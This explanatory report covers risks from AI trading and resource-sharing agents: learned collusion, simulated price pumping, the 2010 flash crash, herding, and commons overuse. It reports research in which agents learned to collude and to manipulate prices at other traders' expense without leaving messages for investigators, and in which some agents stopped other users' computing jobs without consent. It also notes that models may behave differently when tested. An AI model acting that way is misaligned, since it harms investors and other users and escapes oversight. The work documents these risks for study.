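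With a lot of noise, a fund can learn nothing from a price of 107, because random orders could have caused it. The agents often held back anyway, because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose one fund buys 5 shares while the other buys 3, and noise traders are equally likely to buy 6 or sell 6. If the noise traders buy, the price reaches 114 and the first fund loses 10. If they sell, it earns 50. An order of 3 would have earned 0 or 36. The larger order earns more on average, 20 against 18, but it can lose money. Agents correct their overestimates, as pricing agents do, but an agent that happens to lose on a large order stops trying it and may never find out that it is more profitable on average. Noise affects large orders most, so agents tend to drop those.

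Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". They respond differently to changes in the market:

| Change | Collusion through price triggers | Collusion through learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Weaker | Stronger |
| More patient agents | Stronger | Little change |
| Fewer agents | Stronger | Stronger |

Under both mechanisms, when agents colluded more, prices were less informative, mispricing was greater and liquidity was lower. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, adds that the agents colluded when noise was low or high, but not in between. At intermediate levels, there is presumably too much noise for price triggers to work and too little for the bias to matter.

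Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. His objection is partly the same dispute over how to define collusion that appears in the pricing literature. The price-trigger agents punish deviation, so they collude by strategy as well as by outcome. The biased agents collude only by outcome, and Dou and colleagues accept that Calvano's definition may exclude them, though other investors lose in both cases.

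The result may not carry over to real markets. Goldstein argues that experiments on AI agents are more credible than experiments on people because the agents cannot tell a laboratory from the real world. This is true of agents that use a table of Q-values, but Breeden refers to evidence that some AI models behave differently when tested. The simulated market also makes collusion unusually easy, since the same few agents trade in every round and all know exactly what the asset is worth. In a real market, a newcomer who knew that a share priced at 106 was worth 112 would buy it. Trading records cannot yet settle the question because, as Goldstein notes, no available data show which traders use which algorithms.

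### Pumping up a price and unwinding

These agents only react to what has already happened. In a second working paper, the same three economists gave agents some ability to plan, using a design they call coupled Q-learning. An agent that anticipates events can value a purchase partly for the later sale it makes possible.

The new simulation also contains trend followers, who buy because a price has been rising. Suppose an asset's value rises from 100 to 110. The agents buy, and keep buying after the price reaches 110. Trend followers see the rise and join in, which takes the price to 120. The agents sell to them both as the price rises and as it falls back to 110, where it settles. A trend follower who bought at 118 has lost 8.

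As Goldstein describes, the planning agents learned to respond to a real increase in value by pushing the price above the new value, then unwinding their positions at the trend followers' expense. They did this without communicating, and the reactive agents did not do it. The mechanism that coordinates the planning agents resembles a price trigger but is more complicated.

Trend followers are arguably responsible for their own losses because they choose a risky strategy, but anyone else who buys that afternoon also pays 118, including a pension saver whose contribution happens to be invested that day. A fund that borrowed against the asset at 118 may have to sell as the price falls. The agents' profit leaves out all of these losses.

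As with learned collusion over prices, investigators would have no messages to find, and a supervisor would probably see only a strategy that bought early in a rally and sold near the top. Before this research appeared, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised the related worry that neural networks could learn the value of "actively amplifying an external shock" (Reuters, 2024).

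So far, the only evidence that trading agents can learn to manipulate markets is one simulation, which included a group of traders for the agents to exploit. It makes the danger plausible, but nobody has yet caught agents doing this in a real market.

### May 6, 2010, minute by minute

Investors were already worried about Greek government debt on the day of the best-known flash crash. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down about 2.5%. Standing orders to buy the E-Mini, a heavily traded futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

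The staffs of the SEC and CFTC, which regulate American securities and futures markets, reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report that MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises:

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual-fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owns against a fall. |
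| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose software holds positions only briefly, buy many of the contracts, along with other investors. The high-frequency traders end up holding about 3,300. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts. The E-Mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The E-Mini falls another 1.7%, and standing orders to buy drop to $58 million. |
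| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The E-Mini steadies and soon begins to recover. |
| 2:51 | The sell program finishes while prices are rising fast. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

The sell program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. Tying sales to volume usually makes sense, because heavy trading tends to mean plenty of buyers. It failed here because high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then resell those contracts to each other and volume doubles, the program sells 1,800, although no new buyer has arrived.

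The same company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using both manual trading and algorithms that accounted for price and time. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, whereas the program on May 6 sold that many in about 20 minutes.

A second collapse, in individual shares, began at about 2:45. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to pause after a large price move. Staff then had to judge whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and how much more their firm could afford to lose. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares. Many withdrew altogether, which was prudent for each firm but left fewer buyers for everyone else.

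The five-second pause in the E-Mini worked better than a pause by a single firm because it stopped buyers and sellers at once. When one firm pauses, its orders disappear while others keep selling.

Some sell orders could then be filled only at *stub quotes*, absurd prices that market makers post to satisfy a duty to quote at all times. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Many of the sellers were ordinary investors with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls far enough. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Trades below that threshold stood, so an investor whose $90 share sold for $45 did not get it back.

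The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points at its worst, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). It closed 348 points down.

### The dispute over the cause

The official report identified the sell program as the first in the chain of events. It did not name the seller, but many people blamed the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets, according to MarketWatch.

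The program was large enough to matter. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, while investors increasing theirs bought only about 50,000. The program made 35,000 of those sales, more than the gap between sales and purchases.

But the program sold its other 40,000 contracts in the six minutes after the pause, while prices rose. Selling at that pace therefore caused a crash only when there were hardly any buyers, and a full explanation has to include why they had left.

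*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined records of individual E-Mini trades from the day of the crash and the three days before it, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. An LSE article by the researchers explains that these firms tend to buy just before prices rise and sell just before they fall, so they are not simply faster versions of traditional market makers. This habit does little harm on a calm day, but it added to the selling during the crash. A supervisor who watched only one of these programs would have seen it behave as usual.

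Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in a 2019 paper also called *The Flash Crash*, find that arbitrage between the futures and stock markets broke down around the crash, which left E-Mini sellers with only the buyers in the futures market. Normally, if the E-Mini becomes cheap relative to a fund that holds the same shares, arbitrageurs buy the E-Mini and sell the fund, so sellers in the futures market can reach buyers in the much larger stock market. The official interviews partly conflict with this finding, because arbitrage firms said they were still buying the E-Mini up to the pause, though they may have been buying too little.

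In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with manipulating the market and contributing to the 2010 flash crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, though economists doubt that his orders did much to cause the crash.

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded, "There was no one culprit." The evidence supports this. Traders were nervous and buyers were few, one program kept selling regardless of price, and many others responded in ways that made sense for their owners. The externality is hard to assign because changing any one of several programs might have prevented most of the damage.

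None of this required learning or language. The seller's program followed a fixed rule that people had chosen.

### Why forced selling hurts others

Borrowing can turn a small fall in prices into a large one. Suppose a fund owns shares worth 100, bought with 10 of its own money and 90 of borrowed money, and its lender requires the fund's money to stay at 10% of the total. If prices fall 2%, the shares are worth 98 and the fund's own money is down to 8. It can now hold only 80 in shares, so it has to sell 18, almost a fifth of its holdings. Those sales lower the price for other funds in the same position.

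Agents can create the same chain through their own rules. Suppose four agents each sell once if the price falls far enough from 100, and each sale lowers the price by one point. If bad news lowers the price by 2% and all four agents have a trigger at 2%, they all sell and the total fall is 6%. If their triggers are at 2%, 6%, 10% and 14%, only the first agent sells and the total fall is 3%.

This comparison slightly flatters diversity, because the second group is also more patient, with an average trigger of 8%. Adding a group whose triggers are all at 8%, and a larger shock, separates the two effects:

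| Initial fall | All triggers at 2% | Triggers at 2, 6, 10 and 14% | All triggers at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 8% | 12% | 11% | 12% |

After a small shock, the agents' patience helps most, and identical sell triggers are harmless if they are far enough away. After a large shock, identical triggers make every agent sell at once, however patient the agents are. If the triggers differ, one agent does not sell, which helps only a little.

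Suppose someone outside this group has to sell shares that day to pay for a house. With four triggers at 2%, the outsider gets 94 a share instead of 98, and each agent caused 1 of the 4 lost. Each deployer weighed its own possible losses when it chose its trigger and had no reason to count the outsider's. Each deployer also has a reason to make its trigger tighter than the others', since the first agent to sell gets about 98 and the last about 95. If they all do this, smaller and smaller shocks set off the chain.

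Part of the outsider's loss is a transfer to whoever bought at 94. The rest of the economy loses when a sound fund has to close, or when investors keep cash idle because they fear being caught in the next chain.

Forced selling still matters in markets run mostly by people. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that hedge funds cutting their borrowing probably contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs in 2026. These funds borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in several countries. The spillover to other markets was limited, but the report warns that in a period of severe stress such selling could amplify price moves and strain the banks that lend to the funds.

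### Would AI agents sell together?

The four-agent example shows why central banks want to know whether AI agents will act alike. *Herding* means many traders doing the same thing at once, either because they copy one another or reason alike. Two research projects seem to reach opposite conclusions about herding, mostly because one tests copying and the other tests similar reasoning.

Copying other traders can be sensible. Suppose each trader has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Yours suggests that a share is bad, but you know that two earlier traders bought it because their clues suggested it was good. One of their clues cancels yours, leaving a 70% chance that the share is good, so buying makes sense if the price has not yet risen. The next trader faces the same choice, learns nothing new from your purchase, and also buys. Many traders may then buy on the basis of only two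 clues.

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested language models for this kind of herding. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset using a private clue and the history of other trades, but replaced the professionals with four models. Across versions of the experiment, the models followed their own clue in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models ignored their clue because of what others had done in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and even then the models usually traded against the crowd.

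The models gave too little weight to other people's trades, which do contain information, and so passed up profits. After Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to make the most profitable decision, the models began to follow the crowd when that was profitable, though still not readily. Deployers want profit, and Hansen and Lee expect financial firms to tune their models in a similar way, so the basic result is less reassuring than it looks. The models also had human habits, and they made very few rational decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad.

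Trading agents can act alike without observing each other. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied recent price moves, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its value. They removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, then measured how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models. The remainders matched more closely in pairs with higher scores on general ability tests.

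If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of the average across N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as agents are added, but the second does not. For the models tested, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Eight unrelated agents would reduce the variance to about 0.003, but eight of these agents reduce it only to about 0.011. A market can therefore have many agents and still get little of the safety that independent agents would provide.

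Buying models from different companies may not help, since Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a provider. But few of the pairs shared one, so the test could easily have missed an effect. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, so the link with ability is less certain than it appears from the statistics. The remainders include reasonable responses to analysts' opinions, so they are not necessarily mistakes.

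Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced more of the traders who placed random orders. Agents that reason alike can make prices more accurate when their reasoning is right. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments each round, all arguing that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Many agents sold when the true value jumped.

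The comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures how readily models follow misleading text. Real traders also read different things, and some would have bought from the misled agents. The experiment shows how a shared source of information can make accurate agents harmful. It compared only three models, with mixed results, so it does not show that more capable models do more damage.

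| | Hansen and Lee | Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of herding | Copying other traders | Reasoning alike |
| Compared with | Finance professionals | Other models, and random traders |
| Result | Less herding than people, more when guided toward profit | More capable models act more alike |
| Main weakness | Older models, small artificial market | Few models, one asset, uniform false comments |

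These results suggest that language-model agents would be less prone than people to a bubble in which everyone buys because others are buying. They may be more prone to react to the same false news report in the same minute. Neither experiment included borrowed money and forced sales, which can turn similar decisions into a crash.

*Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a simulated market that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, built with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents will manage portfolios there alongside rule-based ones, so that researchers can see which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. The project was still running in June 2026 and had published no results.

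### What central banks concluded in 2026

The Bank of England's public position hardened over about a year. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. When the committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen, it disagreed and pointed to its simulations of AI risks, including herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

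In June 2026, Breeden warned that agents reacting similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their goals drifted from those they had been given. Breeden also doubted that a person could realistically check every action an agent takes. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

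The November *Financial Stability Report* is more measured about trading. Its summary refers to recent incidents that show how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them, but it connects these mainly to cyberattacks, operational failures and dependence on the same suppliers. Its discussion of forced selling focuses on hedge funds' debts. The Bank appears to regard trading agents as a risk that could grow quickly but is less immediate than others.

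At the European Central Bank's forum, Adrian (2026) warned that AI could bring fast, automated trading to markets where assets are harder to sell. Many of these markets have no central exchange, so a trading pause like the one that stopped the E-Mini's fall may be less effective in them.

Nobody has publicly traced a market crash to learning agents or language-model agents. Central banks' warnings concern what such agents could do, and the 2010 flash crash involved trading programs that followed fixed rules. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because large trading firms still give these agents little freedom. If one did help cause a crash, investigators would first have to find out which firms had been using agents, which market data do not currently show.

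## Overuse of shared resources

A *common resource* is something that is hard to keep people from using and that runs short when they use it, such as a fishery, a busy road or a free website. The standing orders in a market are another example. During the 2010 flash crash, every firm that paused its trading left fewer of them for everyone else to trade against. An agent that uses a common resource for profit considers its own gain but not the harm to other users.

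### Depletion, congestion and racing

Overuse takes three forms. *Depletion* occurs when taking more now leaves less for later, as when boats catch fish before the fish can breed. *Congestion* occurs when users slow or block each other at the same moment, as on a jammed road, which clears soon after the cars leave. *Wasteful racing* occurs when users spend money to be first to a prize of fixed size. If ten firms have an equal chance at a prize of 100, each can expect 10, so each may spend 9 on being faster, for a total of 90.

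Restoring an overused fishery requires a smaller catch, but spreading the same drivers across different times may be enough to relieve a congested road. If every firm in a race halved its spending, the same firm would still win.

### One owner and nine agents

Suppose each unit taken from a resource yields 80 − X, where X is the total number of units taken. A single owner earns X(80 − X), which is largest at X = 40. Each unit then yields 40, and the owner earns 1,600.

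If nine agents use the same resource and each maximises its own profit, they settle at 8 units each, or 72 in all. Each unit then yields only 8, so each agent earns 64 and the group earns 576.

When nine agents each use 8 units, none can raise its profit by changing its own use. An agent that goes from 7 units to 8 raises its profit from 63 to 64, while the other eight lose 64 in total. If it cut back to 4 and the others stayed at 8, it would earn 48 and each of the others would earn 96. With *n* agents, total use in equilibrium is 80*n*/(*n* + 1), so joint profit approaches zero as more agents join.

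### Fishing in GovSim

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to see whether language-model agents would overuse a common resource. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so the agents can together take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two equivalent versions replace the lake with a pasture and a river.

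Most of the fifteen models ruined the resource, several of them in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for all twelve months in 53% of runs. Among the more successful models, agents overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk to each other. The resource lasted about four months longer on average when agents were reminded that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount.

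The researchers also added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to agree on limits. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, and the survival rate fell to 33%. A deployer's agent is closer to this newcomer than to the original five agents, whose instructions favoured neither greed nor cooperation.

Newer models do better in at least one similar game. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents with equal power preserved a shared pool for twelve rounds in every run with five of six models, including GPT-5. However, they had little temptation to take more, since an agent that took an extra $3 gained 1 point and gave up 0.75, its quarter of what would have stayed in the pool. When Borah let one agent move last and take as much as it liked, no GPT-5 group lasted all twelve rounds. Agents can therefore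 preserve a shared resource when they have equal power but deplete it once one firm's agent is faster or has more capacity than the rest.

### One agent per user or one for everyone

Businesses share resources such as calendars and computing budgets. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where several people needed the same limited resource. In one arrangement, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In the other, a single agent served everyone.

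The scenarios came from four settings. Researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing, and programmers shared a queue for testing software before a release. Patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, where fitting one in meant moving somebody else. In the fourth setting, groups shared a food order or a travel booking. The table gives results for the first three, with Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second in each cell:

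| Setting | Measure | One agent per user | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Software queue | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the moved patient rebooked | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, one user in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

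Greed explains little of this. In the computing setting, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the group orders, one agent often completed the purchase before another agent's message reached it. When the researchers reran failed episodes but blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured 73% of the requests, compared with 46% in reruns without the block.

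Some agents deliberately harmed other users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher overall, so the group gained while the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk lost out.

Separate agents can outperform a shared one. In the clinic, better instructions raised the teams' success to 95.3% and 91.8%, above the shared agent's. The agents served individual users and had no profit goal, so the experiment is better evidence of poor coordination than of competition to exploit a shared resource.

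### Crowding

Agents can crowd a resource even when any one of them would do better by switching to another. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave agents a choice of two servers, A and B. In one test, nine jobs remained, A could process six of them and B two, and a shared record showed that A had just recovered from a failure. In all 24 runs where Claude Haiku 5.5 agents knew how A could recover and saw the record, all nine chose A, and they finished six jobs out of a possible eight. An agent that switched to B would have raised its chance of success from two-thirds to 100%.

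The agents had the same information and reasoned alike, as the trading agents did in the herding experiments. In two other models, giving each agent a different number, with no instruction on how to use it, spread out the requests and let more jobs finish.

People may adapt when AI agents crowd a shared resource. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes experiments with 480 participants in 36 groups. All-human groups stayed near an even split between roads, but people who shared the roads with agents increasingly took the one the agents avoided. This lowered the group's total cost but divided it unequally between people and agents.

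Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that more sophisticated agents overload a shared resource more than simpler ones do when it can serve fewer than about half of the agents, and less when it can serve more. The experiment used groups of seven agents running on very small models. Johnson set the simplest agents' chance of using the resource to match its capacity, which the other agents did not know. This advantage may be the main reason the simplest agents did well when the resource was scarce.

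The clearest real case of crowding is crawlers, which copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reports that bandwidth use has risen 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* specifies that this bandwidth is used to download images, videos and other media.

Human readers mostly want popular pages, which Wikimedia can serve cheaply from stored copies near the reader. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres. jsr6720's *Robots all the way down* quotes a 2025 post in which the Wikimedia Foundation attributed about 35% of page views, but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic, to bots. By that estimate, a bot's page view causes at least three times as much expensive traffic as a human's. Wikimedia's donors pay for the servers,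 though the benefit of the crawling goes to the crawlers' owners.

These figures come from the organisation that bears the cost, and a crawler that gathers training data does not price, trade or buy anything. Pricing agents that check rivals' pages every few minutes impose the same kind of load, but good figures on its size are lacking.

### Racing for speed and priority

The E-Mini futures contract trades in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index trades in New York. When the price moves in Chicago, the New York price is out of date for a moment, and the first trader to act on it can profit. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied this race in a 2015 paper. Spending on speed shortened the typical opportunity from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but hardly changed the profit from each one. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip between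 the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13.

Ordinary trading records show only the winner of a race. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) obtained London Stock Exchange messages that also recorded failed attempts. Each FTSE 100 stock had about one race a minute, and a typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for over 80% of wins and losses. The researchers estimated that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17% and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide. That $5 billion is mostly a transfer from other investors. The waste is what firms spend competing for it, and trading in batches at set moments would remove most of the reason to spend.

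Blockchain trading bots compete to go first by bidding up transaction fees. On Ethereum, users attach a fee to each transaction, and whoever assembles the next block usually puts the transactions with the highest fees first. Suppose a token is briefly cheaper on one exchange than on another, and the first transaction to exploit the gap will earn $1,000. Two bots may outbid each other until the winner pays $900. The loser's transaction can still enter the block and fail, taking up space that another user wanted. Philip Daian and colleagues documented these bidding wars in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019).

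Kaihua Qin, Liyi Zhou and Arthur Gervais later estimated that traders extracted about $540 million over 32 months by exploiting the order of transactions on Ethereum. As with share trading, this figure measures winnings rather than waste. Most of the winner's fee goes to whoever assembles the block, so the waste is smaller than the fees and consists largely of failed transactions and duplicated effort. Much of the bidding has since moved to private auctions, where losing bids take up less space on the blockchain.

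The bots in both races are mostly specialised programs that follow human-written rules. Language-model agents are far too slow to compete in millionths of a second, but they could help firms find new prizes to race for.

### Ordering and booking too much

Suppose a supplier has 100 units, ten shops each need 15, and the supplier divides its stock in proportion to their orders. If every shop orders 15, each gets 10. A shop that orders 25 instead gets about 15.6 and leaves the others with about 9.4 each. Once every shop orders 25, each gets 10 again, but the supplier now receives orders for 250 units although customers want only 150. It may then build more capacity than customers need.

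Language-model buyers stock up when they expect a shortage. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025) simulated a drug market in *ShortageSim* and found that early public alerts increased stockpiling and made shortages harder to resolve. However, the market had only one buyer, so the result cannot show buyers taking stock from each other.

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) simulated a supply chain that imports through a port. After a first warning gave a 50% chance of the port closing, agents running on three of four models ordered 1.8 to 3.3 times as many extra units as a simple rule based on the expected shortage. Retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, although only the importer depended on the port. Under the simple ordering rules, such buying drained the importer's stock before the port closed. Warnings raised total costs by about 7%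 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the smaller increases for the other two models could be due to chance. The agents were supposed to minimise the whole chain's cost, so they over-ordered by misjudgment. A profit goal would also give the shops a motive to buy stock before others could.

Bad ordering also spreads up the supply chain. In the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each orders from the next. Goods take weeks to arrive, so small changes in customer demand become large swings in orders at the factory, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

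Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had language models play all four roles in a supply chain game. The best set-up had costs up to 80% lower than those of student teams, so agents may well reduce waste on average. But their results were erratic. Over 30 runs of the same game, GPT-5 mini's total cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644. With another model and identical customer demand, the retailer's orders varied little between runs, while the distributor's and factory's varied far more. A spending cap that prevented panic orders cut GPT-5 mini's average cost by 25%.

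The players in that game share one goal. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) instead scored each agent on its own company's cash and stock. The variance of retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and at the top of the supply chain it was 13 to 179 times. The agents often ordered nothing for a while and then ordered a large batch. A textbook ordering rule also caused large swings, with variance at the top about 41 times that of customer demand in normal conditions, so the use of language models explains only part of the problem. This was a small pilot with three demand patterns, and one supplier's variance ratio changed 17-fold when Amar repeated an identical game.

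There is even less evidence on bookings, and published measurements of language-model agents hoarding them are lacking. An agent can secure a table by reserving at three restaurants and cancelling two an hour before dinner, at no charge to its user. The restaurants lose customers, and other diners see no free tables. Bots have booked restaurant tables to resell them, and a New York State law that took effect in 2025 bans unauthorised resale.

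### When restraint is collusion

If agents held back, outsiders would benefit in most of these cases but would usually suffer in a market with customers, even though the agents' arithmetic can be the same in both. Suppose nine firms in the Q = 100 − P market choose how much to sell. If they sell Q units in total, the price is 100 − Q and the profit on each unit is 80 − Q. The shared resource has the same formula, so the nine firms also settle at 72 units and would also earn 1,600 in total if they cut back to 40.

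| Total taken or sold | Users of the shared resource | Sellers in the market | Customers in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 576 | 576 | 2,592 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 800 |

Restraint adds 1,024 to the value of the shared resource. In the market, it adds the same 1,024 to the sellers' profit but takes 1,792 from customers, for a net loss of 768. An agent that sees only quantities and profits cannot tell whether it is conserving a resource or acting as a cartel, so if its developer trains it simply to cooperate with other agents, it will choose 40 in both cases.

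Some prompts that help agents conserve a shared resource do harm when agents compete on price. GovSim agents conserved more fish after a reminder of what would happen if everyone took too much. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents raised their prices after a similar thought about the consequences of a price war. The single shared agent in *Worse Together* has the same problem, because an agent that allocates a clinic's appointments well would be running a cartel if it allocated customers among rival shops.

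What matters is who would have had the units that the agents gave up. In a commons, they remain for other users, now or later. In a market, nobody makes them, and buyers who would have paid more than the cost go without. A few cases test this:

- *Shops agree to order only what they need during a shortage.* This is conservation. Every shop still gets its 10 units, and the supplier learns the true demand.
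- *The same shops agree to offer the supplier a low price.* This is collusion, and the supplier loses.
- *Trading firms agree to stop buying faster equipment.* They save money, but other investors pay as much as before. The agreement reduces waste and still gives outsiders nothing.
- *Fishing fleets that supply all of a town's fish agree to catch less.* This can be both. Customers pay more today but may have fish next year. If the fleets cut their catch further than the stock needs, the likely reason is the price.

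Communication poses a similar difficulty, because its effects depend on who is sharing information. Amar's agents acted for companies that supplied and bought from each other. They used a public message board mostly to share their own orders, stock and forecasts, which can smooth a supply chain. Amar's rules allowed this but banned side payments and agreements that hurt end customers. If four competing shops posted the same kind of information, it could help them keep prices high.

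### Ostrom's conditions

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who freely share a resource will ruin it. Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) with villages that had looked after pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries. She identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements had in common. Agents on a single booking platform could meet many of them, but crawlers on the open web meet few:

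| Ostrom's condition | Agents on a booking platform | Crawlers on the open web |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Accounts identify users | Owners can hide |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Platform can match limits to capacity | Sites set their own, with uneven effect |
| Users help make the rules | Rarely | Rarely |
| Monitoring | Logs record each booking | Sites see traffic but not always its source |
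| Penalties that start small and grow | Warnings, then suspension | Slowing or blocking, which crawlers can evade |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Platform's complaints process | Few |
| Outside authorities let users organise | Limited by competition law | Limited by competition law |
| Layers of rules for large systems | Possible | Weak |

Software makes monitoring easier than it was for the villagers Ostrom studied, who had to watch the canal themselves. But a deployer that cheats can replace its agent or open another account, whereas a villager who cheated would keep meeting the same neighbours for decades.

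In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested whether agents could govern themselves in a version of the GovSim fishery. Five agents proposed rules as short computer programs, voted on them and had to follow those that passed. When fish were plentiful, the community survived without anyone starving in 75% of runs with self-government and 52.5% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could not feed everyone, the share was 2.5% with self-government and zero without it. The agents often drafted rules that would have removed a member to save the rest, but then voted them down. A starting reserve of 100 units raised survival to 27.5%, mostly because agents could share it out instead of expelling anyone.

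The right to organise is the hardest of Ostrom's conditions to extend to competing firms, because competition law restricts the agreements they may need to manage a commons. In the United States, a 1934 act addresses this problem for fishermen by letting them catch and sell together, but the government can intervene if they raise prices unduly. Firms whose agents share a website or a scarce supply have no comparable exemption, and an agreement between them to limit their use could look like a cartel even when it protects everyone else.

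## Why nominal supervisors do not step in

Competing firms may need a legal exemption to restrain their agents together, but each firm is free to restrain its own. Its supervisor can lower a price, slow an order or switch the agent off without asking anyone outside the firm. Few supervisors seem to do so, as with the German petrol stations that left their pricing software to run unattended. Inattention is part of the reason, and better screens or training could help with that, but there are also financial reasons that would remain even if the supervisor noticed everything.

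### Five conditions

Supervision is *effective* when the supervisor:

1. sees the harm,
2. understands what is causing it,
3. has time to act before most of the damage happens,
4. has the power to act, in practice as well as on paper,
5. wants to act.

Supervision is *nominal* when the formal power exists but any one of these conditions fails. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

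A supervisor can have the time and power to step in and still supervise only nominally. Suppose a shop's agent in the Q = 100 − P market has learned to keep its price at 60. The supervisor has had months to notice and could enter a lower price in seconds. But 60 looks like it gives a healthy margin, because the screen doesn't show the competitive price of 20. Even if the supervisor worked that out, cutting the price to 20 would reduce the shop's profit from 800 to zero.

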